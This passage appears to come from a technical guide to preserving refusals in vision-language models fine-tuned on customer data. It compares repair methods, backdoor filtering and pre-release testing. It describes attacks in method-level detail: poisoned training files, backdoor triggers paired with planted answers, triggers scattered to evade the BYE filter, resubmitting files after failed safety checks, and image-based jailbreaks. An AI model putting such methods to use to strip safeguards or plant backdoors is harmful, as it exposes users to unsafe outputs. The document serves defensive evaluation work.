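The figure of 600 is invented, but Wang, Che and colleagues did find that the two lists overlap heavily across the backbone's layers. HPA sets α separately for each layer, between 0.4 where the safety scores are much larger than the task scores and 0.8 where they are much smaller. With an α of 0.6, a shared column with a safety score of 0.9 and a task score of 0.5 gets 0.60, while one that scores 1.0 on both gets only 0.40. HPA therefore restores the first column, even though the second matters slightly more for safety.

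For a LoRA update BA, restoring a column of W is equivalent to setting the same column of A to zero, so the update's output no longer depends on the corresponding input. HPA's selection is therefore similar to null-space projection but cruder, because it blocks individual inputs rather than combinations of them. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that blocking combinations would preserve more safety for the same number of blocked directions, but no one seems to have tried this within HPA.

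### What the orthogonal step removes

HPA also edits the columns that it doesn't restore. With ΔW = W_new − W_old, it replaces W_new with

W_old + ΔW − c W_old, where c = ⟨ΔW, W_old⟩ / ‖W_old‖²

The inner product multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds the results. Wang, Che and colleagues describe this as removing the part of the update that lies in the subspace spanned by the old parameters, which should reduce interference with earlier tasks.

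As written, the formula removes only one direction. The inner product treats each matrix as a single long vector, and c is a single number. For example, let W_old have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let ΔW have rows (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 0.1). Then

c = (2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1) / (2² + 1²) = 0.14

and the adjusted update has rows (0.02, 0.4) and (0, −0.04). It is perpendicular to W_old but can still point in three of the four possible directions. A 4096-by-4096 matrix has about 16.8 million directions, and the step removes one of them.

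Rearranging the formula gives (1 − c) W_old + ΔW, so the step only rescales the old weights slightly and leaves the customer's update unchanged. It has little in common with null-space projection. Removing everything that W_old spans from the update wouldn't work either, because a full-rank matrix spans every input direction and none of the update would remain.

### Results on harmless data

Wang, Che and colleagues tested HPA on the six-task sequence where EWC and SPPFT had failed to preserve safety. The table below gives the results on clean data after the last task. Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training data. Mean ASR covers two parts of VLGuard and the Ch3EF benchmark.

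| Method | Mean ASR | Average of six tasks | Average without Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the six tasks | 2.86% | 11.78 | 12.83 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.56% | 65.68 | 57.49 |
| Replay | 31.07% | 69.25 | 54.71 |
| Model Tailor | 28.29% | 68.79 | 53.39 |
| Safe Delta | 5.02% | 73.32 | 59.57 |
| HPA | 4.75% | 75.73 | 61.91 |

The six-task average isn't an accuracy because it includes Flickr30k caption scores, which are above 100 for every fine-tuned model here. Without Flickr30k, HPA's advantage over plain fine-tuning shrinks from 10 points to 4.4, and Replay and Model Tailor fall below plain fine-tuning.

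Safe Delta and HPA both undid almost all of the safety loss. They are effectively tied on safety, with a gap of about four out of the 1,487 harmful requests in the three tests.

Model Tailor normally restores about 90 percent of the weights, while HPA restores about 10 percent. If Wang, Che and colleagues kept the 90 percent setting, Model Tailor's result implies that which weights are restored matters far more than how many. Model Tailor keeps the changes that matter most for the new task, and those changes apparently also cause much of the damage to safety.

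The scores on each task show how much the repair lowers performance. The tasks are in training order, and the last column gives the score of a model fine-tuned only on that task.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Safe Delta | HPA | This task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving questions | 19.32 | 33.67 | 35.01 | 49.63 |
| ImageNet | 45.19 | 46.36 | 60.48 | 93.96 |
| Flickr30k captions | 106.64 | 142.10 | 144.80 | 152.60 |
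| Finance charts | 85.23 | 83.78 | 82.73 | 86.56 |
| ScienceQA | 81.13 | 80.35 | 78.99 | 83.42 |
| TextVQA | 56.60 | 53.67 | 52.36 | 56.60 |

HPA scored 52.36 on TextVQA, the last task, compared with 56.60 for plain fine-tuning. It also scored two or three points lower on each of the two tasks before that, but it forgot much less of the first three. Nearly all of its lead over Safe Delta comes from ImageNet, and Safe Delta did slightly better on the last three tasks.

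Most customers bring one task, so HPA would lower their score on it without the benefit of remembering earlier tasks. The forgetting scores that Wang, Che and colleagues report imply that the average score right after learning each of the first five tasks was about 93 with plain fine-tuning and 85 with HPA. Those averages include the captioning score, so the loss on an ordinary task may be closer to the 4.2 points on TextVQA.

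The benefit also depends on the order of the tasks. In a different order, which started with ScienceQA and ended with the finance charts, plain fine-tuning had an average task score of 85.17, compared with 79.45 for HPA.

The test is easier than real use in some ways. VLGuard supplied part of the model's safety training and two of the three safety tests, and the 8 calibration examples follow VLGuard's categories of harm. The tests include neither FigStep nor reworded requests, and they don't measure over-refusal. HPA aims to restore the model's earlier behavior, including its faults, so a model that had learned from VLGuard to refuse anything beginning with "Share" would probably do so again.

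The starting model was also unusual because it had safety training but no visual instruction tuning. It was LLaVA-1.5 after its first training stage, and it scored 0.02 on TextVQA. A provider would normally start from a finished VLM, which has less to learn from the customer's data. Restoring weights might then reduce task performance less, but this has not been tested.

### Which component restores safety

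Wang, Che and colleagues tested HPA's components separately in runs where harmful examples made up 0.1 percent of the data, so the scores differ from those above. The comparison still shows what each component contributes.

| Components used | Mean ASR | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.22% | 66.69 |
| Columns with the highest safety scores | 6.02% | 73.49 |
| Shared columns only | 11.51% | 74.16 |
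| Safety-only columns, then shared ones | 9.67% | 74.82 |
| Same, with the orthogonal step (full HPA) | 7.22% | 76.62 |

Restoring the columns with the highest safety scores accounts for all of the safety gain. Balancing safety scores against task scores, as the full method does, mostly improves task performance and makes the model slightly less safe. A provider that cares more about refusals than about the last point or two of accuracy could omit the balancing step.

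The orthogonal step lowered the ASR by 2.5 points and raised the task average by 1.8. These gains are surprising because the step removes only one direction out of millions and would barely change a random update. The low-rank updates in these runs also can't closely resemble a full-rank W_old, so c should be small. Tiny changes may have grown over six rounds of training, the software may do more than the formula describes, or the difference may be noise between runs. The comparison needs to be repeated with several random seeds before providers can rely on this step.

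Restoring more columns improved safety but reduced task performance, and the model needed at least about 10 percent of them restored to stay reasonably safe. Increasing the number of safety examples from 8 to 16 lowered the mean ASR from 7.22 to 5.87 percent and the task average from 76.62 to 74.87. Going up to 128 examples brought no further improvement.

HPA restores the fewest columns in the deepest layers, on the grounds that these hold more knowledge about the task. This choice deserves more scrutiny because the refusal direction drifts strongly in deep layers, as Du and colleagues found, and damage can move there when earlier layers stay fixed. The good results on VLGuard suggest that restoring 5 percent was enough in that test, but fine-tuning on customer data that mainly changes the deepest layers could require restoring more.

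### When merging fails

Merging requires a safe model whose weights correspond to those of the customer's model. Having the same architecture isn't enough. Suppose a small network has two internal units and adds their outputs with weights of 1 and −1. Another network computes the same thing with the units in the opposite order, so its weights are −1 and 1. Averaging the two networks gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs 0.

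Two models with a common ancestor usually avoid this problem, because fine-tuning doesn't reorder the units. Lee, Kim and colleagues merged their safety-tuned Llama 2 Chat VLM with one built on Tulu 2, which also descends from Llama 2. The merged model had a text ASR of 1.2 percent, an image ASR of 1.8 percent and an unchanged visual score of 61.6. They warn that merging may work less well when the models' training or safety alignment differs more. A provider that offers Qwen, Gemma and Llama models would need a safety-tuned version of each, and a new one whenever the developer releases new base weights. Safety-tuning Lee, Kim and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter VLM took about an hour on four H100 GPUs.

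The safe model also has to be good at refusing the right requests. If its refusals depend on how a request is worded, the merged model will have the same weakness.

Restoring the backbone's old weights while keeping a newly trained projector gives the backbone inputs it wasn't trained on. A provider that didn't freeze the projector during fine-tuning should therefore merge or restore the projector along with the backbone.

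The harder failure occurs when safety and the task depend on the same weights, which the large overlap between HPA's two lists suggests is common. Keeping the customer's change to a shared column loses some safety, and undoing it loses some task performance. Averaging only spreads the loss over more weights. Merging works well when a partial update is enough for both purposes, as it was when 40 percent of a safety update stopped nearly all attacks. If the customer's task needs almost its full update, no merging ratio will preserve both safety and task performance.

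Sometimes fine-tuning is meant to remove the same behavior that a safety method restores. For example, if a clinic fine-tunes a model to stop refusing to explain medicine labels, HPA could bring those refusals back unless the provider leaves medical requests out of the safety examples.

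## Deliberately harmful image-text training data

A customer who wants a model without refusals can build a training file for that purpose, or hide a few harmful examples in an ordinary one. The provider can screen the file, restrict what the model learns from it, or repair the model afterward. Researchers have tested all three defenses on VLMs, though mostly against mild attacks.

### What the services screen out

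OpenAI scans each image before training and drops any that shows people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. It still trains on the rest of the file, according to its vision fine-tuning guide. These exclusions seem aimed more at preventing certain uses of the finished model, such as identifying strangers or solving CAPTCHAs, than at preserving refusals.

The filters also block harmless projects. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, an OpenAI forum thread from soon after the October 2024 launch, wguo6358 complained that the filter had rejected almost 80 percent of a set of industrial photographs, but later realized that some of them showed faces by accident. Another customer estimated about 100 false positives in 22,000 images, and a third had trouble with AI-generated cartoon characters. An OpenAI employee replied that cartoon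 people count as people, and that only customers at a high enough trust tier can train on images of humans.

In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a thread from early 2025, a customer lost 1,730 of 9,443 examples, or 18 percent, and was almost certain that most of the lost images were plain photographs of plants. The error message listed faces and people together with broken links and invalid file formats, so the cause remained unclear. A few complaints show that a customer may lose a good part of a dataset without learning why, but they can't establish how often the filter is wrong.

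An image filter also misses most of what makes a training example harmful. A photograph of an empty kitchen passes the filter whatever the instruction and answer contain, so catching a harmful answer requires checking the text. Microsoft's Azure service has a text check, and *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes checks for harmful content in both the training data and the fine-tuned model's outputs. Even a good text filter solves only part of the problem, since removing the flagged examples from LLaVA's training data restored only some of its refusals.

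By December 2026, OpenAI's service was available only to a shrinking group of customers. Since July 2, only organizations that had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could start new jobs, according to OpenAI's deprecation schedule. In February 2026, Microsoft extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for its current customers. An older Microsoft troubleshooting page lists people, faces and CAPTCHAs as exclusions, nearly the same list as OpenAI's.

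Other services document different rules. Google Cloud's image tuning guide limits the number and size of images. OpenAI's filter would drop the guide's sample training record, which describes a man standing on a road. AWS's *Preparing data for SFT on Amazon Nova 2* sets rules for the format, size, number and storage location of images. Either company may screen content in ways these guides don't cover.

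A stricter image filter would hinder customers who tune Gemini to flag harmful images, a use Google Cloud suggests, because they have to upload examples of those images. Whether a training file with harmful images is dangerous depends on the answers in it.

### Filtering out backdoors by attention

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called a trigger. To plant one, an attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and pairs them with a chosen answer. The trained model works normally on images without the trigger, so a test of task accuracy won't reveal the backdoor.

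Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, found that a backdoored model's attention weights can reveal a trigger in an image. These weights determine how much each part of the image influences the next token the model generates. The model's attention spreads over the relevant objects in an ordinary image, but much of it concentrates on the trigger when one is present.

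Their method, BYE (short for Believe Your Eyes), measures this collapse with entropy:

H = −Σ aₜ log aₜ

where aₜ is the share of attention on image vector t. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image vectors, so perfectly even attention has an entropy of ln 576 ≈ 6.36. If 90 percent of the attention falls on four vectors and the rest spreads evenly, the entropy is only about 2.2.

BYE works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole file, including any poisoned examples.
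2. Run every training example through the fine-tuned model. At each layer, record how the model distributes its attention over the image when it begins the answer, and compute the entropy.
3. For each layer, fit two bell curves to the entropies of all the examples. Keep the layer if the curves are far enough apart, meaning that |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) is at least 2, where μ and σ are each curve's mean and standard deviation.
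4. Average each example's entropy over the layers kept, fit two bell curves again, and delete the examples in the lower group.
5. Fine-tune again on the remaining examples.

The provider doesn't need any clean reference data, but has to pay for two training runs.

Rong and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the training images in four datasets, using a small patch as the trigger and a fixed phrase as the planted answer. The table shows how often a test image with the patch produced that phrase.

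| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain | LLaVA-1.5-7B, BYE | InternVL2.5-8B, plain | InternVL2.5-8B, BYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 97.3% | 0.05% | 97.1% | 9.0% |
| IconQA (diagrams) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 6.9% |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 82.8% | 1.4% | 76.6% | 12.4% |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 7.2% |

The largest loss in task performance was about two points, for LLaVA on ScienceQA. In that setting, deleting a random fifth of the examples had almost no effect on the backdoor, which still worked 97.1 percent of the time. ZIP, an existing defense that cleans each image when the user submits it, lowered the backdoor's success rate only to 66.5 percent and reduced accuracy by nearly 12 points.

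The backdoor didn't always work more often when BYE missed more poisoned examples. In LLaVA's IconQA run, BYE missed 13.6 percent (about 136), and the backdoor still disappeared. In InternVL's RSVQA run, BYE missed about two, and the backdoor worked 7.2 percent of the time. BYE may tend to miss examples whose trigger the model never learned, but that wouldn't explain the InternVL result.

At a 10 percent poisoning rate, the low-entropy group is large enough to form its own curve. Ten poisoned examples among 10,000 would probably be too few, and BYE might then delete nothing or delete the wrong group.

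BYE could also delete the customer's best data. To spot a hairline crack in a gear, a model has to concentrate on a very small part of the photograph, much as it does with a trigger. If photographs of damaged gears have lower entropy than photographs of sound ones, BYE could delete the examples of defects that the customer wants the model to learn. The four test datasets contain nothing quite like these photographs, so a provider should check a sample of the deleted examples before the second training run.

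BYE is also unlikely to catch ordinary harmful examples. A harmful instruction with a compliant answer needs no trigger, so there is no patch for the model's attention to concentrate on. The planted phrase in these tests was itself harmless, so the results show that BYE can remove a backdoor but do not show whether it preserves refusals.

### Ten harmful examples per task

Wang, Che and colleagues tested several defenses by repeating their six-task sequence with plainly harmful material making up 0.1 percent of the training data. Five of the tasks have 10,000 training examples and ScienceQA has 12,726, so each task had roughly 10 to 13 harmful items. The researchers didn't specify what these items contained.

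The first two columns of results give the mean attack success rate (ASR) after the last task. The other three break down the harmful-data result by test. SEFE trains a model on tasks in sequence, varying the style of the training answers and protecting weights important to earlier tasks.

| Method | Mean ASR, clean data | Mean ASR, 0.1% harmful | Harmful instruction, harmless image | Harmful image | Ch3EF |
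|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.56% | 58.22% | 81.54% | 45.70% | 47.43% |
| EWC | 42.35% | 59.45% | 83.15% | 47.96% | 47.23% |
| Replay | 31.07% | 55.46% | 77.24% | 42.31% | 46.82% |
| SEFE | 42.46% | 46.80% | 82.62% | 27.60% | 30.18% |
| Model Tailor | 28.29% | 40.52% | 67.20% | 15.16% | 39.19% |
| SPPFT | 46.35% | 63.95% | 93.91% | 80.09% | 17.86% |
| Safe Delta | 5.02% | 24.26% | 50.90% | 5.66% | 16.22% |
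| HPA | 4.75% | 7.22% | 1.43% | 5.66% | 14.58% |

A few dozen harmful examples in a training set of more than 62,000 raised the mean ASR of plain fine-tuning by almost 16 points. The average task score didn't fall (66.69, compared with 65.68 with clean data), so neither the customer nor the provider would have noticed anything wrong from task performance alone.

Replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into later training, lost most of its advantage over plain fine-tuning. If those examples included harmful items, the model would have seen some of them more than once. SPPFT again performed worst.

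Safe Delta's mean ASR rose from 5.02 percent with clean training data to 24.26 percent with harmful data. Nearly all of the increase came from harmful instructions about harmless images, where its ASR rose from 1.25 to 50.90 percent, or from about 7 to about 284 of the 558 requests in that test. It still tied with HPA on harmful images and was less than two points behind HPA on Ch3EF.

One possible reason is that the injected items paired harmful instructions with ordinary pictures, which taught the model to comply with this kind of request. Safe Delta's estimate of the safety loss may also have missed this category. A calibration set of only harmful images wouldn't be enough to explain the result, because HPA used such a set and held up. Wang, Che and colleagues report a single score for each method, with no error range, so repeated runs could also give different results. Whatever the cause,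 a provider that tested only with harmful images would have approved a model that answered half of the harmful instructions in the other test.

HPA's increase was small, from 4.75 to 7.22 percent. Most of it came from Ch3EF, where the model answered about 71 of 487 harmful requests, up from 45. That is the best result here for a VLM repair on contaminated data, but only one training item per thousand was harmful. This is less than three times the rate that Llama-Guard flagged in LLaVA-1.5's ordinary training data, so the test is more like a customer including harmful data by accident than doing so deliberately.

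### Higher shares of harmful data

Gulati and Raval trained a VLM on much more harmful data. They paired about 1,800 photographs of faces with leading questions and racially stereotyping answers written by two larger models. They used 1,500 of these examples to fine-tune Gemma3-4B for one epoch with LoRA. The updates covered both the image encoder and the backbone.

Gulati and Raval wanted to find out whether the damage would spread beyond faces. Betley and colleagues had found that narrow harmful training can make text models behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Gulati and Raval tested Gemma with 250 ordinary questions about everyday photographs and 150 text prompts. They sampled three answers to each question. The judge model scored the answers for misalignment on a scale that runs up to 100, and they kept the worst score.

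On the image questions, the original model averaged 1.37. After training on entirely harmful data, the score rose with the LoRA rank, from 39.12 at rank 8 to 70.71 at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256. A low rank therefore limited the damage but was still far from preventing it. The damage was less visible on text prompts, where the score at rank 128 was 41.19.

Gulati and Raval also varied the share of harmful examples at rank 128, filling the rest of the data with harmless ones. With 10 percent harmful data, about 150 examples, the score was 39.12. Raising the share to 100 percent less than doubled the score. This suggests that a provider gains little by removing most of the harmful examples if a few hundred remain. However, the shape of the curve at low shares depends on the 10 percent result, which matches the rank 8 result exactly, including its error of 1.51, so one of the two may be a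 copying mistake.

These scores aren't attack success rates, and several features of the test push them upward. Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three answers and told the judge to choose the higher range when uncertain. The judge also gave high scores to answers that were simply broken, including a 95 for describing a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the picture. The comparison is with the original Gemma rather than one trained on safe answers to the same faces, so some of the increase could come from fine-tuning that damaged the model's general abilities. Averaging the three scores instead gave the same trends, which makes the direction of the results more reliable than their size.

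They then tried two repairs on the rank 128 model. The first was another round of fine-tuning, on about 2,000 safe examples from BeaverTails-V, an image-text safety dataset. These came from a different subject area, because a provider usually wouldn't know what the harmful data had been about. The second was activation steering, which changes the model's hidden states while it runs and leaves the weights alone. Gulati and Raval computed the average difference c between the hidden states of the fine-tuned and original models at one layer, then replaced each hidden state h with

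h − αc

where α sets the strength of the correction.

| Repair | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.71 |
| Steering at layer 20, α = 1.1 | 55.34 |
| Steering at layer 20, α = 1.7 | 50.36 |
| Steering at layer 25, α = 1.1 | 55.32 |
| Steering at layer 25, α = 1.7 | 69.09 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 40.79 |
| Original model | 1.37 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the score by about 42 percent but still left it far above its original level. Steering reduced the score less and was sensitive to its settings. At layer 25, raising α from 1.1 to 1.7 undid almost all of the improvement, probably because the answers became less coherent.

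Gulati and Raval argue that the misalignment occupies a small subspace, since ten directions account for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the fine-tuned model's activations. If so, a projection method might remove it with little computation. But they computed these directions from the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the original model's, and ordinary activations may be just as concentrated. The modest results from steering along a single direction also don't show whether the misalignment occupies a small subspace.

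When a file is entirely harmful, the provider can fully repair the model by deleting the LoRA update, which restores the original weights. Partial repairs are only worth considering when the file also contains a legitimate task. The mixtures with 10 to 75 percent harmful data are closer to that situation, but Gulati and Raval tested the repairs only on the model trained entirely on harmful data and didn't measure whether a useful skill survived.

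They also used no defense during training. The best evidence on defended models at such shares of harmful data comes from the text experiments, where GuardSpace remained effective at 20 percent and CWAC gave only partial protection at 50 percent. Neither experiment included harmful images.

### Attackers who know the defense

An attacker who knows how a defense works can shape the data to avoid it, and most of these experiments don't test for that. Rong and colleagues partly tested it by scattering several triggers across each image, which should make attention less concentrated. BYE's recall fell from 94.7 to 88.6 percent and its precision from 98.8 to 78.8 percent, so about one in five of the deleted examples was clean. The backdoor worked only 1.2 percent of the time afterward. This is encouraging, but they didn't optimize the triggers to evade the entropy score.

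HPA's 128 task examples come from the customer's file, which creates a weakness that wouldn't show at 0.1 percent. With 0.1 percent harmful data, the expected number of harmful examples among them is

128 × 0.001 ≈ 0.13

so there is usually none. With 10 percent it is about 13. HPA would then treat weights that help produce harmful answers as useful for the task and become more reluctant to restore them. A provider can avoid this by screening the 128 examples by hand, or by using the simpler version of HPA that ignores the task scores. Neither change would help if the harmful data altered more columns than HPA restores, which is only about a tenth of them.

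HPA's eight safety examples cover only privacy, risky behavior, deception and hateful speech. An attacker could therefore use training data that weakens the model's refusals of some other kind of request, and the safety scores may barely reflect the damage.

Attackers can also learn from the provider's own checks. OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 categories of harm, blocks it if too many answers fail in any category, and tells the customer which ones it failed. An honest customer needs this information to fix the data, but an attacker can use it to revise the file and try again. OpenAI's forum replies suggest two ways to make this harder. The company kept its first error messages vague to prevent abuse, and it reserves training on human images for more trusted customers. A provider could also limit how often a new customer may resubmit a file after a failed safety check, and have a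 person review the file before the next attempt.

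## Testing the fine-tuned model before release

A defense can work on one customer's data and fail on another's, so the provider has to test each finished model. It needs to compare the defended model with the original and with a version fine-tuned on the same data without the defense. That last version requires an extra training run, but without it the provider can't tell what the defense contributed.

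*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports a test of Safe LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on school math. The safest version solved 49.7 percent of the problems, compared with 45.9 percent for the original model and 68.5 percent for plain LoRA. The defense had therefore removed most of what the training added, which a comparison with the original model alone would not show. Another Safe LoRA version solved 67.8 percent and still cut the rate of harmful replies from 6.9 to 3.2 percent.

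### The procedure

1. Before training, write down the highest ASR, the highest over-refusal rate and the largest loss of accuracy that would be acceptable. It's tempting to choose limits afterward that fit the model already at hand.
2. Train the plain version with the same data, LoRA rank, learning rate and number of steps as the defended one.
3. Run all three versions on the tests below, using the customer's system prompt and sampling settings. Leave out any prompt that also appears in the safety data or the calibration set.
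4. Label every reply as a refusal, an answer, or irrelevant. Use two judges, and have people read the replies on which they disagree and a random sample of the rest.
5. Compare each result with its own limit, allowing for sampling error.

| Test | What to include | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Direct requests and rewordings of them | Original model |
| Harmful image-text requests | Requests with an unrelated picture, requests typed into an image, and harmful pictures with neutral questions | Original model |
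| Harmless requests that look harmful | Alarming wording, with and without an image, and ordinary questions about alarming pictures | Original model |
| Visual tasks | The customer's own test images and one general benchmark | Plain fine-tuning for the customer's task, original model for the benchmark |

### Text-only tests understate the damage

Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on stereotyping answers about faces. At a LoRA rank of 128, the model had a misalignment score of 41.19 on text prompts and 70.71 on questions with images. At a rank of 8, a text-only test would have missed almost all of the misalignment. However, they used different questions in the two tests, so the images may not account for the whole gap.

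*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* makes a cleaner comparison because it changes only the image. It tests open VLMs on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, with and without a blank image. The image made 10 of the 22 model settings stricter and 7 looser, counting reasoning modes separately. Two of the models were versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B from Zong and colleagues, one trained on the cleaned data and one trained with VLGuard mixed in.

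| Training | Input | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned data | Text | 61.8% | 20.9% | 1.11 |
| Cleaned data | Text and blank image | 29.3% | 4.8% | 1.12 |
| VLGuard mixed in | Text | 87.2% | 56.8% | 0.96 |
| VLGuard mixed in | Text and blank image | 95.4% | 71.9% | 1.10 |

The last column measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones:

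d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that refuses both kinds of request equally often has a d′ of 0.

On text alone, the VLGuard model refused harmful requests more often than the other model, by 25 percentage points. With a blank image, the difference was 66 points. The gap in over-refusal also grew, from 36 points to 67. A text-only test would therefore have badly understated how much the defense increased both refusals of harmful requests and over-refusal.

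The two models' d′ values are nearly the same, so on these requests VLGuard made the model stricter without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The harm in these requests is all in the text, so the comparison doesn't measure what a model learns from VLGuard about harmful images. Everyday photographs had about the same effect as the blank image in most settings.

### Passing a fixed benchmark

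Rewording FigStep's prompt was enough to get answers from a VLGuard-trained model that had refused every original FigStep request. A provider should therefore write several versions of each harmful request, with different openings, and report single-attempt and multiple-attempt results separately.

Moving the harm into the image can matter even more. Li and colleagues tested this with 472 harmful intentions, combining three kinds of written query (a harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral request for the steps of the pictured activity) with eight image conditions. These include no image, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and harmful text inside an image. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 79.2 percent of the harmful requests without an image, but only 10.4 percent of the neutral requests paired with a harmful picture. For Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, the refusal rate fell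 from 98.5 to 50.8 percent.

Commercial models have this weakness too. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) got harmful answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 for 40.9 percent of requests made through images, compared with 10.7 percent for a text equivalent.

The grid also shows over-refusal that a text-only test can't detect. Qwen3-VL-32B refused 1.1 percent of the unrelated harmless questions when they were asked on their own and 24.8 percent when they were paired with a harmful picture. This would be a serious fault for a customer who reviews user uploads.

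Sometimes the best reply is an answer with a warning, rather than a refusal or a plain answer. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 VLMs to describe images of harmful written instructions. They wanted the models to describe the image and warn about its content, but even the best model, GPT-5 Nano, did so only 12.9 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4 percent of the time and GPT-5 only 2.8 percent. The provider has to decide which of these replies count as correct before running the test.

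### Judges disagree

A test that only checks for refusal phrases counts every other reply as an answer, including nonsense. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) sorted Llama 3.2 Vision's replies to FigStep into hand-picked categories. Twelve percent were refusals of some kind, 4 percent answered the request, and 84 percent didn't follow the instruction at all. Even a phrase list that caught every refusal would have given an ASR of 88 percent, while a judge looking for harmful answers would have given about 4 percent.

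Classifiers can also underestimate or overestimate harm. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Llama Guard 3 gave lower attack success rates than phrase matching, partly because it didn't classify some of the sensitive topics as harmful. When *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions, the model began answering safety prompts with single letters. Llama Guard rated many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0 to 48.7 percent.

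A customer who trains a model to reply "defect" or "no defect" could easily cause the same problem, so the procedure has a separate label for irrelevant replies. The provider can also rewrite some safety prompts as yes-or-no questions, so that the model can answer them meaningfully in its usual format.

General-purpose language models aren't interchangeable as judges either. *MUSE* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 190 replies from multi-turn conversations. They agreed on 83.7 percent, but GPT-4o labeled 12.1 percent of the replies as compliant and GPT-5.2 only 4.7 percent. The judge's instructions also matter. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies using 12 differently worded prompts. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that it labeled harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, depending on the prompt.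 For GPT-4.1's replies, the share varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

Automated safety judges compare poorly with human labels. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), automated judges flagged 352 of 1,435 replies to harmless prompts as harmful, while people flagged only about 45. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they did only slightly better than chance on adversarial attacks.

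Changing the judge affects models' attack success rates (ASRs) more than their ranking. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models with a keyword list and with a language model. The keyword list gave higher ASRs, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. A provider can therefore trust the difference between its three versions more than any single ASR, if it uses the same judge and judging prompt for all three.

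Detecting refusals by matching a list of phrases is less reliable if the defense changes how the model refuses. A reasoned refusal that begins by describing the image may contain no phrase on the list, so this method could make the safer model look worse.

### An average can hide a failure

After safety training, one LLaVA-NeXT model in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* had an attack success rate of 0.06 percent on MM-SafetyBench and 38.4 percent on FigStep. The average of 19.2 percent hides the high rate on FigStep. Averaging visual scores can also hide failures, such as the MME collapse after VLGuard training.

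Different benchmarks can lead to opposite conclusions. After math training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent, another set of harmful requests. A provider should set a separate limit for each benchmark and check the results for each category of harm and each way of presenting it.

### Sampling error

Suppose a model answers none of 500 harmful prompts. If its true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

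p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

so a true rate of about 0.6 percent is still possible at 95 percent confidence. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of prompts. A perfect score on the 50 or so FigStep questions about one topic still allows a failure rate of about 6 percent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

The real uncertainty is larger, because prompts written from one template aren't independent. The calculation also covers only requests like those in the test.

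Safety results also vary between training runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, the models fulfilled between 73 and 82 percent of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. A provider approving one finished model only needs to test that model, but it can't apply the result to a model retrained on the same data. To conclude that a defense works in general, it needs to test models trained with several seeds.

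### A worked decision

In this invented example, a provider has two defended models for the customer who inspects machine parts. It set these limits in advance:

- The upper end of the 95 percent interval for the ASR must be below 5 percent for text and 8 percent for image-text requests.
- The upper end of the interval for over-refusal must be below 15 percent.
- Accuracy on the customer's task may be at most 3 points below plain fine-tuning.
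- The general benchmark score may be at most 3 points below the original model's.

All the numbers in the table are invented. Every harmless request in this test comes with an image.

| | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text answered (of 500) | 20 | 110 | 5 | 15 |
| Harmful image-text requests answered (of 1,000) | 120 | 400 | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 500) | 50 | 15 | 140 | 55 |
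| Parts judged correctly (of 1,000) | 600 | 900 | 885 | 890 |
| General benchmark correct (of 1,000) | 700 | 690 | 640 | 685 |

Candidate A has the lower ASR, at 1 percent for text and 2 percent for image-text requests. But it refuses 28 percent of the harmless requests (interval 24 to 32 percent) and loses 6 points on the general benchmark, so it fails both limits.

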